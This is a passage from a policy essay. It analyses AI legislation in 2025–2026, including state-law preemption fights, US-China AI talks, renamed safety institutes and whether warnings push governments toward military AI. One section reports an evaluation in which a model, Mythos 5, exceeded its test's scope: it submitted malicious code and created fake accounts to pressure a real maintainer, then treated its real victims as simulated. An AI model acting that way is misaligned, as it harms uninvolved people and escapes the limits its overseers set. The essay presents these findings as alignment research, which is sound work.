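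Kingdon's best example is mass transit. Its supporters first wanted federal money for buses and trains to relieve traffic congestion. When pollution became a national worry, they said transit would clean the air, and during the energy shortages of the 1970s they said it would save fuel. They had settled on the solution first, then presented it as the answer to whichever problem was in the news. They weren't necessarily being dishonest, since a full train plausibly does all three.

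A policy window that opens because of an alarm, unlike one that opens on a schedule, such as when a law is about to expire, opens without notice and may close quickly. On 9 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A week later, Everett and Gold judged that the window before the midterms was essentially shut. Nobody can write and negotiate a new law in a week, so only proposals already far along had a chance.

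Kingdon's account is easier to apply to past events than to future ones, because almost any law can be described afterwards as a meeting of three streams. It also doesn't distinguish good matches between a problem and a policy from bad ones. A safety advocate who had waited since 2023 with a plan for testing models and a lobbyist who had waited with a plan to abolish state AI laws would both be policy entrepreneurs.

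### What gets a legislator's attention

Policy entrepreneurs first have to get a legislator's office to listen. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested how they might do this on AI by working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, while a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

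According to their summary in The Living Library, the researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These increases are relative, so if 100 offices in a control group had engaged, about 134 would have engaged in a story group of the same size. The gap between stories and expert information is small, and the researchers concluded only that stories worked at least as well. An ethical framing of AI also worked about as well as an economic one.

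Legislative offices engaged more in states with less previous experience of AI policy. This helps people who want to warn about AI, and equally people with a product or a pet project to promote. The stories included growing competition between the United States and China, which might lead a legislator towards subsidies for AI companies, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, which might lead one towards limits on police technology. Neither story is about losing control of a model.

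The experiment measured attention at a very early stage. A click may come from a junior aide, and it doesn't show that the legislator changed their mind, sponsored a bill or voted differently. A safety advocate who gets a sympathetic hearing has also only gained early attention, and most decisions about what goes into a law come afterwards.

### Riders and bundles

Legislators can attach one measure to another in several ways. A rider is a provision added to a bill on a different subject, usually a must-pass bill. A bundle joins measures that might each fail alone, so that supporters of one have to vote for the others. People in Washington call a bill a Christmas tree when many members have added their own provisions to it, like ornaments. This is easier in the Senate than in the House, because senators can often offer amendments unrelated to a bill's subject.

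The effort to override state AI laws used most of these methods. In May 2025 Cruz suggested a moratorium on those laws at a Senate hearing. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that supporters argued a patchwork of state laws was holding back American companies and helping China. Republicans put the moratorium into their budget reconciliation bill. A Senate rule keeps provisions out of such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Cruz was holding $42 billion "hostage". The bill text also provided for radio spectrum auctions.

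After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, admitted that this "wasn't the best place" for it. "But we're still looking at other places," he told reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). His remark suggests that the leaders had already settled on preemption and were looking for a bill to attach it to.

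Scalise's party did find other places for preemption. By June 2026 the White House was offering to combine it with child safety bills, and by September it was part of a draft law on catastrophic AI risk. Over sixteen months, supporters had proposed it alongside a tax bill, a defence bill, a child safety package and an AI safety bill. They had to offer more over time. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* observed that neither attempt in 2025 included a meaningful federal standard, while both Senate proposals in 2026 gave opponents something they wanted.

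Most of the other measures in the 2026 negotiations were older than the campaign for preemption:

| Measure | First proposal in Congress | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks for online material | 1990s; courts blocked a 1998 law that relied on them | June package |
| Legal protection for companies that share information on cyber threats | Before 2015, when it became law | Trahan–Obernolte draft |
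| Kids Online Safety Act | February 2022 | June package |
| NO FAKES Act | Draft in October 2023, bill in July 2024 | June package |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill on AI accountability | November 2023 | Basis of the September talks |
| Preemption of state AI laws | May 2025 | All three |

The Kids Online Safety Act and the age checks are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The NO FAKES Act and the Thune–Klobuchar bill came after the open letter of March 2023, so they might have been influenced by that earlier wave of concern. None of the six began as a response to the break-outs or resignation of 2026.

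### The June package

In early June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Marsha Blackburn over a bundle of AI and online safety measures. It wanted Congress to override some state AI laws. In return, Axios reported, it would support tech bills that members wanted. Blackburn's office listed the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements.

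The Kids Online Safety Act would give online platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as the promotion of eating disorders. The NO FAKES Act would give people control over digital imitations of their voice and likeness. Blackburn had worked on both for years. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) recounts that the Senate passed the children's bill 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger package, but that the bill died in the House.

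Each side lacked something the other could supply. The children's bill had plenty of votes in the Senate but had failed in the House, where the president's backing might help. The president supported preemption, but it had just lost badly in the Senate, partly because of Blackburn. She had practically stated her terms in July 2025, when she abandoned her compromise with Cruz. Until Congress passed preemptive legislation "like the Kids Online Safety Act", she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." The Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart* quoted her almost a year before the White House offered her roughly those terms.

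It is uncertain how long the override would have lasted. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) gave a term of three years and credited the story to Axios. But Axios reported that term for a separate House proposal and gave none for Blackburn's package. Blackburn's spokesperson said only that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

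The negotiations soon ran into trouble. Free speech groups objected, and the House advanced a version of the children's bill that lacked the duty of care and that the Senate would not accept. Trump met Blackburn and Cruz on 20 July but did not endorse the package. Duball cited reports that Cruz doubted the package would pass the Senate, and then reports that he would back it anyway. At that point the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year. Cruz later cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess.

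Blackburn's office talked about "kids, creators, and communities", and her bills address harms to children and performers. She had wanted these bills since 2022 or 2023 and was still using them for their original purpose, so the package was not an attempt to exploit the fear of extinction. Child safety campaigners would have had to accept preemption to get a law they had sought for years, and many might have thought the trade worthwhile.

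But a deal that is fair to the people negotiating it can still harm others, and this one could have. If the override had reached California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, safety advocates would have lost their main legal achievements, and nothing on Blackburn's list would have replaced them.

### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

On 4 June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a different trade in a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described what the states would get in exchange.

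The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines with the same thresholds as SB 53. The plan would have to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Twice a year, a licensed outside organisation would check each developer's compliance and judge whether its plan was adequate, according to ArcaMax.

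The draft is a serious response to the danger, and in some respects it is stronger than the state laws it would displace. California's SB 53 requires no outside audits, and the Illinois law requires them only once a year. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

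Safety groups opposed it anyway. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but said this did not justify preemption. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, said the draft would turn the floor on state legislation into a ceiling. A state can now add to what others require, but under the draft it would have to wait three years to do so, however quickly AI changed. Massachusetts state senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* shows that many state lawmakers felt the same way. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry and labour groups also had complaints.

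The draft also included other measures. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* noted that one would make companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs. Another would extend until 2035 the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The law's long-term renewal had stalled, partly because some politicians disliked the federal cybersecurity agency. The extension has some connection to AI safety, because sharing this information might help contain a model that breaks into computers. The layoff reports have no connection to AI safety, though they would leave the audits intact.

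### The September talks

The Senate was preparing its own bill. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had worked together on AI since the previous Congress. Their November 2023 bill dealt mainly with transparency reports and certification for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure. It passed committee in 2024 but went no further.

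After Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026, the successor to that bill suddenly looked important. Gold reported two days later that Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz might introduce it the following week, and that her sources thought no other AI safety bill could pass before 2027. Companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft. Congressional aides told Roll Call that the bill built on the senators' earlier work, so LaCasse's claim, which drew on Gold's reporting, that the resignation had largely motivated it goes too far. The resignation improved the chances of a bill already under way, much as Kingdon would have predicted.

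But the alarm may also have changed what the draft contained. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that congressional aides and others described to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. These terms go well beyond the 2023 bill. The draft would also override state AI laws.

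The senators did not all describe the danger the same way. Cruz wrote on X that the legislation would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Coxon had warned about AI that improves itself until people cannot control it. A law based on Cruz's description might do the valuable work of stopping a model from helping a terrorist make a virus, but not require anyone to check whether the model could escape its developer. The negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell whose description the legislation followed.

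*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cantwell made her objections public on 9 September. She was the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle the bill, but she was not part of the negotiations. In March she had said she was committed to developing a federal standard, according to *AI & Tech Brief* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), and she now objected to the terms. On the Senate floor on 15 September she asked for strong standards with "independent testing" and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Klobuchar also wanted government experts to verify and test models, and the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests.

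The bill also faced opponents more powerful than Cantwell. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies could "self-police". Even senators who favoured a bill did not treat it as urgent. Several told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week, and Thune wondered whether his bill would get "any traction".

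On 29 September, three weeks after the resignation, the talks were stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

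There is not much evidence that the demand for preemption blocked a safety law that would otherwise have passed. Cantwell objected to preemption, among other things, but a bill without it would still have faced a hostile president and Speaker, and it might have lost Cruz's support as well.

### The case for preemption

People can want a single national law for reasons other than weakening regulation. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it cannot easily build separate versions for Illinois and Texas. PBS reported that Altman told Cruz in 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules. Semafor quoted a statement that startups would find such a system virtually impossible to navigate.

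There is also an argument about democracy. If companies design their models to satisfy the strictest state, that state in effect makes policy for the whole country. The Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* set out this concern, with California as the obvious example. A voter in Ohio has no say in who governs California. If advanced AI really could threaten the whole country, the federal government also seems the natural body to deal with it, because it has the classified intelligence, the weapons experts and the power to negotiate with China.

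These arguments are weaker against the laws that safety advocates care most about than against state AI laws in general. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) replied that the fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. For instance, New York modelled its final law on California's. The heaviest duties in both laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small startups have little to fear from them. Startups have more reason to worry about the many state laws on how businesses use AI, which the Trahan–Obernolte draft would leave alone.

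The argument that the danger is national supports a federal law to address it, but not removing state laws and putting nothing in their place. American law on medical devices is a useful comparison. In 1976 Congress barred states from imposing safety requirements different from the federal ones on these devices. The Supreme Court allowed lawsuits over a device that federal regulators had merely cleared as similar to an older product (*Medtronic v. Lohr*, 1996), but later held that the law blocked many lawsuits over a device they had rigorously reviewed (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008). In both cases, how far federal law overrode state law depended on what the federal government had done.

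### When a trade becomes redirection

Accepting preemption of state laws could be reasonable in exchange for a strong federal safety law. The September draft, as Reuters' sources described it, would have let the government stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, which California's SB 53 does not do. An advocate might well give up SB 53's transparency rules to get that power, and the deal would not be bad just because companies also wanted it.

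Advocates would have given up more than it seems, though. The override could take effect at once, while the power to block a model would be useful only if officials chose to use it, and in September 2026 those officials worked for a president who considered the danger a hoax. Advocates would also have given up laws that states had not yet written. The Trahan–Obernolte draft limits that loss by ending preemption after three years.

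Preemption meets most of the conditions for redirection. Its supporters wanted it before the alarm of September 2026, it does not by itself make models safer, and Congress had rejected it twice. Whether it was part of an honest exchange therefore depended on the rest of the bill. If negotiators had weakened the duty of care, dropped the power to block models and kept preemption, the result would have been redirection. Nothing passed in September, so the negotiations remained unfinished.

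A federal law does not have to preempt state laws. Preemption was part of the bargain partly because Cruz chaired the committee and Republicans controlled both chambers. In early December, after the Democrats won the November elections, the three main proposals on frontier AI before Congress would all have left stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer, though none had become law.

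## When a warning of danger leads governments to seek the technology

Some critics think warnings about AI could do more harm than any bad deal on preemption. A government persuaded that AI could overpower humanity may decide to build it first, and advocates would then have helped bring about the danger they warned of.

### Landau-Taylor's argument

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, made this case in a 2025 essay in Palladium magazine, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. "Doomers" is his word for people who fear that AI will cause extinction, and he admits that it is rude.

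He argues that advocates can win regulation only by convincing officials that superintelligence is possible and would be enormously powerful, and that officials who believe this will not stop at regulating it. Every time in the past hundred years that the US government has become convinced that a powerful new technology matters, it has driven research and development for military purposes. He expects it would do the same with AI, probably employing many of the people who now work for private companies, so a successful campaign to slow AI down would speed it up. Some supporters of a pause share this worry about their own campaign.

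Landau-Taylor also argues against delay. Many advocates want regulation because it would give society more time. He replies that more time helps only if society gets better at handling the technology, and he thinks American institutions are getting worse at handling anything. If he somehow became convinced that superintelligence was coming soon, he would want it even sooner, before those institutions declined further. He thinks people who fear AI would do more good by making governments, universities and companies more competent.

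He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, but his prediction about governments could hold anyway, because officials act on what they believe. The prediction does assume that officials believe in AI's power largely because of the advocates, and that this belief pushes them to build AI more than to restrain it.

The essay is also unclear about how much faster AI would arrive. In one passage, Landau-Taylor expects regulation only to move the same research and researchers from companies to the government. That would not speed up AI development unless the government added money or took less care.

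### The precedent of the founders

His main evidence is that warnings have already had this effect on technology founders. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, donated to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit built around the warnings of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the movement, also invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff left in 2021 to found Anthropic, citing ideas about safety.

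Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two of the movement's leaders in 2013 why they expected a campaign about the danger to help, since it might inspire people to speed up the research. He writes that both knew the objection and thought it entirely plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk.

These connections are good evidence that the warnings drew money and talented people into building AI. It is harder to say how much slower AI would have advanced without the warnings. In 2017, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had plenty of commercial reasons to pay for their work.

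The founders' behavior is also an imperfect guide to how governments will act. Landau-Taylor concedes that he and others who raised the objection in 2013 had imagined something like the Space Race, with countries competing against each other. Instead, American companies competed for profit. His prediction about governments had not come true by the time he repeated it in his essay. A founder who thinks AI is dangerous also has few ways to stop other people from building it, whereas a government can forbid it.

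### From a dangerous technology to a dangerous rival

A theory from political science helps to explain how a warning about a technology could become a reason to build it. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a matter of security through a process that starts with a "securitising move". Somebody presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and claims that the threat justifies emergency measures outside the normal rules of politics. The move becomes securitisation if the relevant audience accepts it. The theory applies whether the threat is real or imaginary.

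The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction comes close to a securitising move, since it presented humanity as in danger and the technology as the threat. But Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde observed that appeals on behalf of all humanity rarely work as well as appeals on behalf of a state or nation, partly because rivalry with other nations strengthens people's attachment to their own. A defence ministry is also responsible for protecting only its own country. When its officials take up a warning about AI, they are likely to see their country as in danger and a rival who might get the technology first as the threat.

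This reverses the remedy. If nobody can control a superintelligence, its owner's nationality makes little difference, and every country is safer if nobody builds one. But if the fear is that China will have one, the United States may feel safer building its own first. Secrecy and haste then look like precautions, although they make accidents more likely. The officials have not necessarily misunderstood anything, because a hostile government with a superintelligence it could control would also be a serious threat.

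In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe a similar effect on engineering standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations invoke an arms race and existential risk to hurry AI into military systems that would fail the usual tests. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. While the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed limiting the risk that nuclear power could impose on the public to about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and let others decide which were acceptable.

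Starr's example shows that a country can compete with a rival without lowering its safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about who is to blame for lowering them. They often don't distinguish companies that want to sell to the military from groups that want to restrain those companies, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings or the sales pitches led to the lower standards.

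### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Two months before Landau-Taylor's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had asked for almost exactly what he predicted. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to study how the relationship with China affects American security. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The Commission wanted the Pentagon to ensure the project had national priority.

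It is much less clear that safety advocates had persuaded the commissioners. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's judgement that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by critical technology. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. His argument does not depend on warnings about extinction. A commission whose job is to study China will also tend to see any important technology as part of the rivalry.

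One plausible link to the safety movement is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. He predicted that the US government would take charge of developing AGI within a few years, and he argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. People in political circles read the essay, and Ivanka Trump recommended it online. But Aschenbrenner relied heavily on how fast the companies' models were improving, so even commissioners who got the idea from him might have been responding to that improvement rather than to the danger.

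If Congress funded such a project because of warnings about extinction, that would be the worst kind of redirection, because the project would probably increase the danger. But the Commission can only advise, and it did not need those warnings to make its case.

### Two renamed institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, after that year's warnings, and renamed them in 2025. Because the warnings had helped create the institutes, these changes are a good place to look for securitisation.

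Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government's examples all involved people using AI to do harm, and did not include loss of control.

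In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence.

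Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name fitted what the team had always done. In that statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he did mention the missing danger, citing a warning from an international report led by Yoshua Bengio that risks might come "from the models themselves". He said that the country must not ignore them.

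The institute's publications since then largely support him. In July 2026, while testing models' hacking abilities, it found that some of them had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) quotes the institute's view that the episode pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", because agents had exceeded their authority and caused trouble without anyone deliberately misusing them.

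The institute then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had done it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated copies of the original test and examined its reasoning. It frequently concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, giving invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise anyone who tests models to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

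This is research on loss of control, and it grew out of the cybersecurity testing that the new name emphasises. The institute has also tested whether models working as coding assistants would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case in the four models it examined. The renaming did not end this kind of work, though outsiders cannot tell whether the institute would have done more of it under its old name.

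The American institute's stated mission changed more. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center would be industry's main contact in the government and test commercial models under voluntary agreements. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and help to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards".

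One of the centre's tasks was to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. Safety advocates worry about covert behaviour in any advanced model, including American ones. Lutnick's department also promised to look for vulnerabilities in American systems, but it mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with foreign ones. Kyle had told Parliament that the British institute would test models "wherever they come from".

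American observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group wanted the centre to survive, so it had a reason to stress continuity. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece republished by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The centre's list of tasks fits Carvao's reading better.

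The American change can be explained without the fear of AI, though. A new president had taken office in January, and his administration opposed much of its predecessor's AI policy. Neither government turned its institute into a developer of advanced models, as Landau-Taylor's prediction would require. The American case shows only that a government can keep a safety body and direct it against a rival.

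### The talks between the United States and China

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It was not clear which incidents would justify using it, or what the governments would tell each other.

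The United States and China used different names for the technology and described its danger differently. The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the fear that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

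Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI but acknowledged that it had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

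The following day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced that the presidents had agreed on one rule, under which neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also called an American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict, because the military rule had "nothing to do with competition". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the rule will work.

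Bessent's remark about dangerous Chinese models is a good example of how a warning about the technology can become a warning about a rival. But his administration also accepted a limit on its own armed forces, even if nobody can yet verify it. That limit would do little about the advocates' main worry, since a company's model could escape its test environment without any military involvement. The incident channel is more relevant to that worry, because if a runaway American model broke into Chinese networks, a quick call might keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But the channel would help only after someone had already lost control of a model.

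### Would governments have wanted AI anyway?

Governments were competing over AI before legislators heard much about the risk of extinction. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and an open letter asked for a pause in AI development.

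People from the safety movement had some influence in Washington by then. Landau-Taylor gives the example of Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, rose through the American security establishment and became head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the military. So the early date of these policies does not completely rule out a contribution from the movement, and warnings could also make a government that already wanted AI want it more.

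Marcus made a similar charge in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, would not accept these limits and turned to OpenAI. Marcus suggested that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because advocates had spent years telling Washington that AI would change the world. This guess depends on his belief that the models were unreliable and oversold, and his list of their weaknesses is now out of date. The more useful the models are to an army, the less its interest in them needs to be explained by advocacy.

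### What the extra time is for

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, answered Landau-Taylor's argument against delay more directly. In a discussion of his essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the commenter objected that most people who talk about buying time want it for technical work on alignment. The commenter argued that technical progress tends to accumulate, while institutions can decay, so a researcher in 2032 could use everything people had discovered by 2031 even if Congress had become less competent.

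Landau-Taylor accuses advocates of not explaining why going slower would lead to better decisions, but his own summary of their case includes a reason. He reports their view that research on making AI powerful is outrunning research on aligning it, and a delay could give alignment research time to catch up. The delay might not be long enough, since one view in the same LessWrong discussion is that even 100 years of work might not solve the technical problems. And if regulation led the military to take over the research and hurry it, there would be no delay.

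### Restraint, and who wants it

The claim that the American government reacts to every powerful technology by developing it for war is also too broad, because President Richard Nixon ended the country's biological weapons programme in 1969. Responses to AI have been mixed. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws, although state governments could not have launched a Manhattan Project instead. The European Union's AI Act regulates the most powerful models but exempts systems used only for military purposes. Landau-Taylor might see that exemption as support, but the EU has limited authority over its members' defence.

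The strongest evidence against him is that the politicians in Washington who take warnings about AI most seriously aren't the ones most eager to build it. Hawley and Blumenthal want the government to test advanced models, and Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. Trump, who wants above all to beat China at AI, dismisses the danger.

Landau-Taylor could answer that politicians who hear the warning remember only how powerful the technology would be. Trump's fondness for the word "superintelligence" would fit this explanation, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name did much to spread the warning. But AI executives have also used the word for years to describe what they hope to build, and Trump may have picked it up from the many he meets.

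### Separating the advocates' influence from commercial progress

The order of events could help show how much the advocates contributed. If military budgets for AI rose after open letters and resignations but not after major product releases, that would suggest the warnings caused the increases. Some events can't be used in this comparison, such as Coxon's resignation, which came so soon after the summer's break-outs that a budget increase that autumn could be a response to either.

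Internal documents would be better evidence. Officials have to justify requests for money, and their memos might cite advocates' warnings, demonstrations by companies or intelligence about China. Officials can leave out what persuaded them, but a large collection of memos would show which arguments they expected to work. Historians may have to wait decades for the classified memos.

Researchers could also compare countries. If governments that had heard little from safety advocates pursued military AI as eagerly as Britain and the United States, the advocates probably made little difference. The comparison would have to allow for each country's wealth, its AI industry and its enemies, which is difficult with so few countries at the frontier.

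An experiment would be the best way to test whether warnings cause governments to seek the technology or merely coincide with their interest in it. Researchers could adapt Schiff and Schiff's study of state legislators' offices to congressional staff, giving some a warning about extinction, others a demonstration of what the newest models can do, and a control group neither. They could then ask each group how much the government should spend on military AI and whether it should require safety tests before a model's release. If Landau-Taylor is right, the warning would raise support for military spending, perhaps by as much as the demonstration. If the warning raised support only for safety tests, he would need to explain why learning that AI is powerful did not make staff want the Pentagon to build it.

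## Whether fear of AI serves the AI companies

Critics suspect that OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings about AI are good for business, because frightened lawmakers may pass rules that protect the two companies from competitors.

The suspicion draws on an old idea in economics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. A few companies with much at stake will hire lobbyists, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars have little reason to resist. Established companies especially want the government to control who may enter their market. One of Stigler's examples was the agency that licensed American airlines, which had not approved any new major carrier since Congress created the agency in 1938.

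This is the classic form of regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from an industry's influence. Under this definition, a company can capture regulation by weakening it as well as by using it to keep rivals out. Lobbying alone is not capture, since a company may ask for a law that benefits everyone. A rule that matches what a company wanted isn't necessarily capture either, a point that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) takes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter.

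### Bootleggers and Baptists

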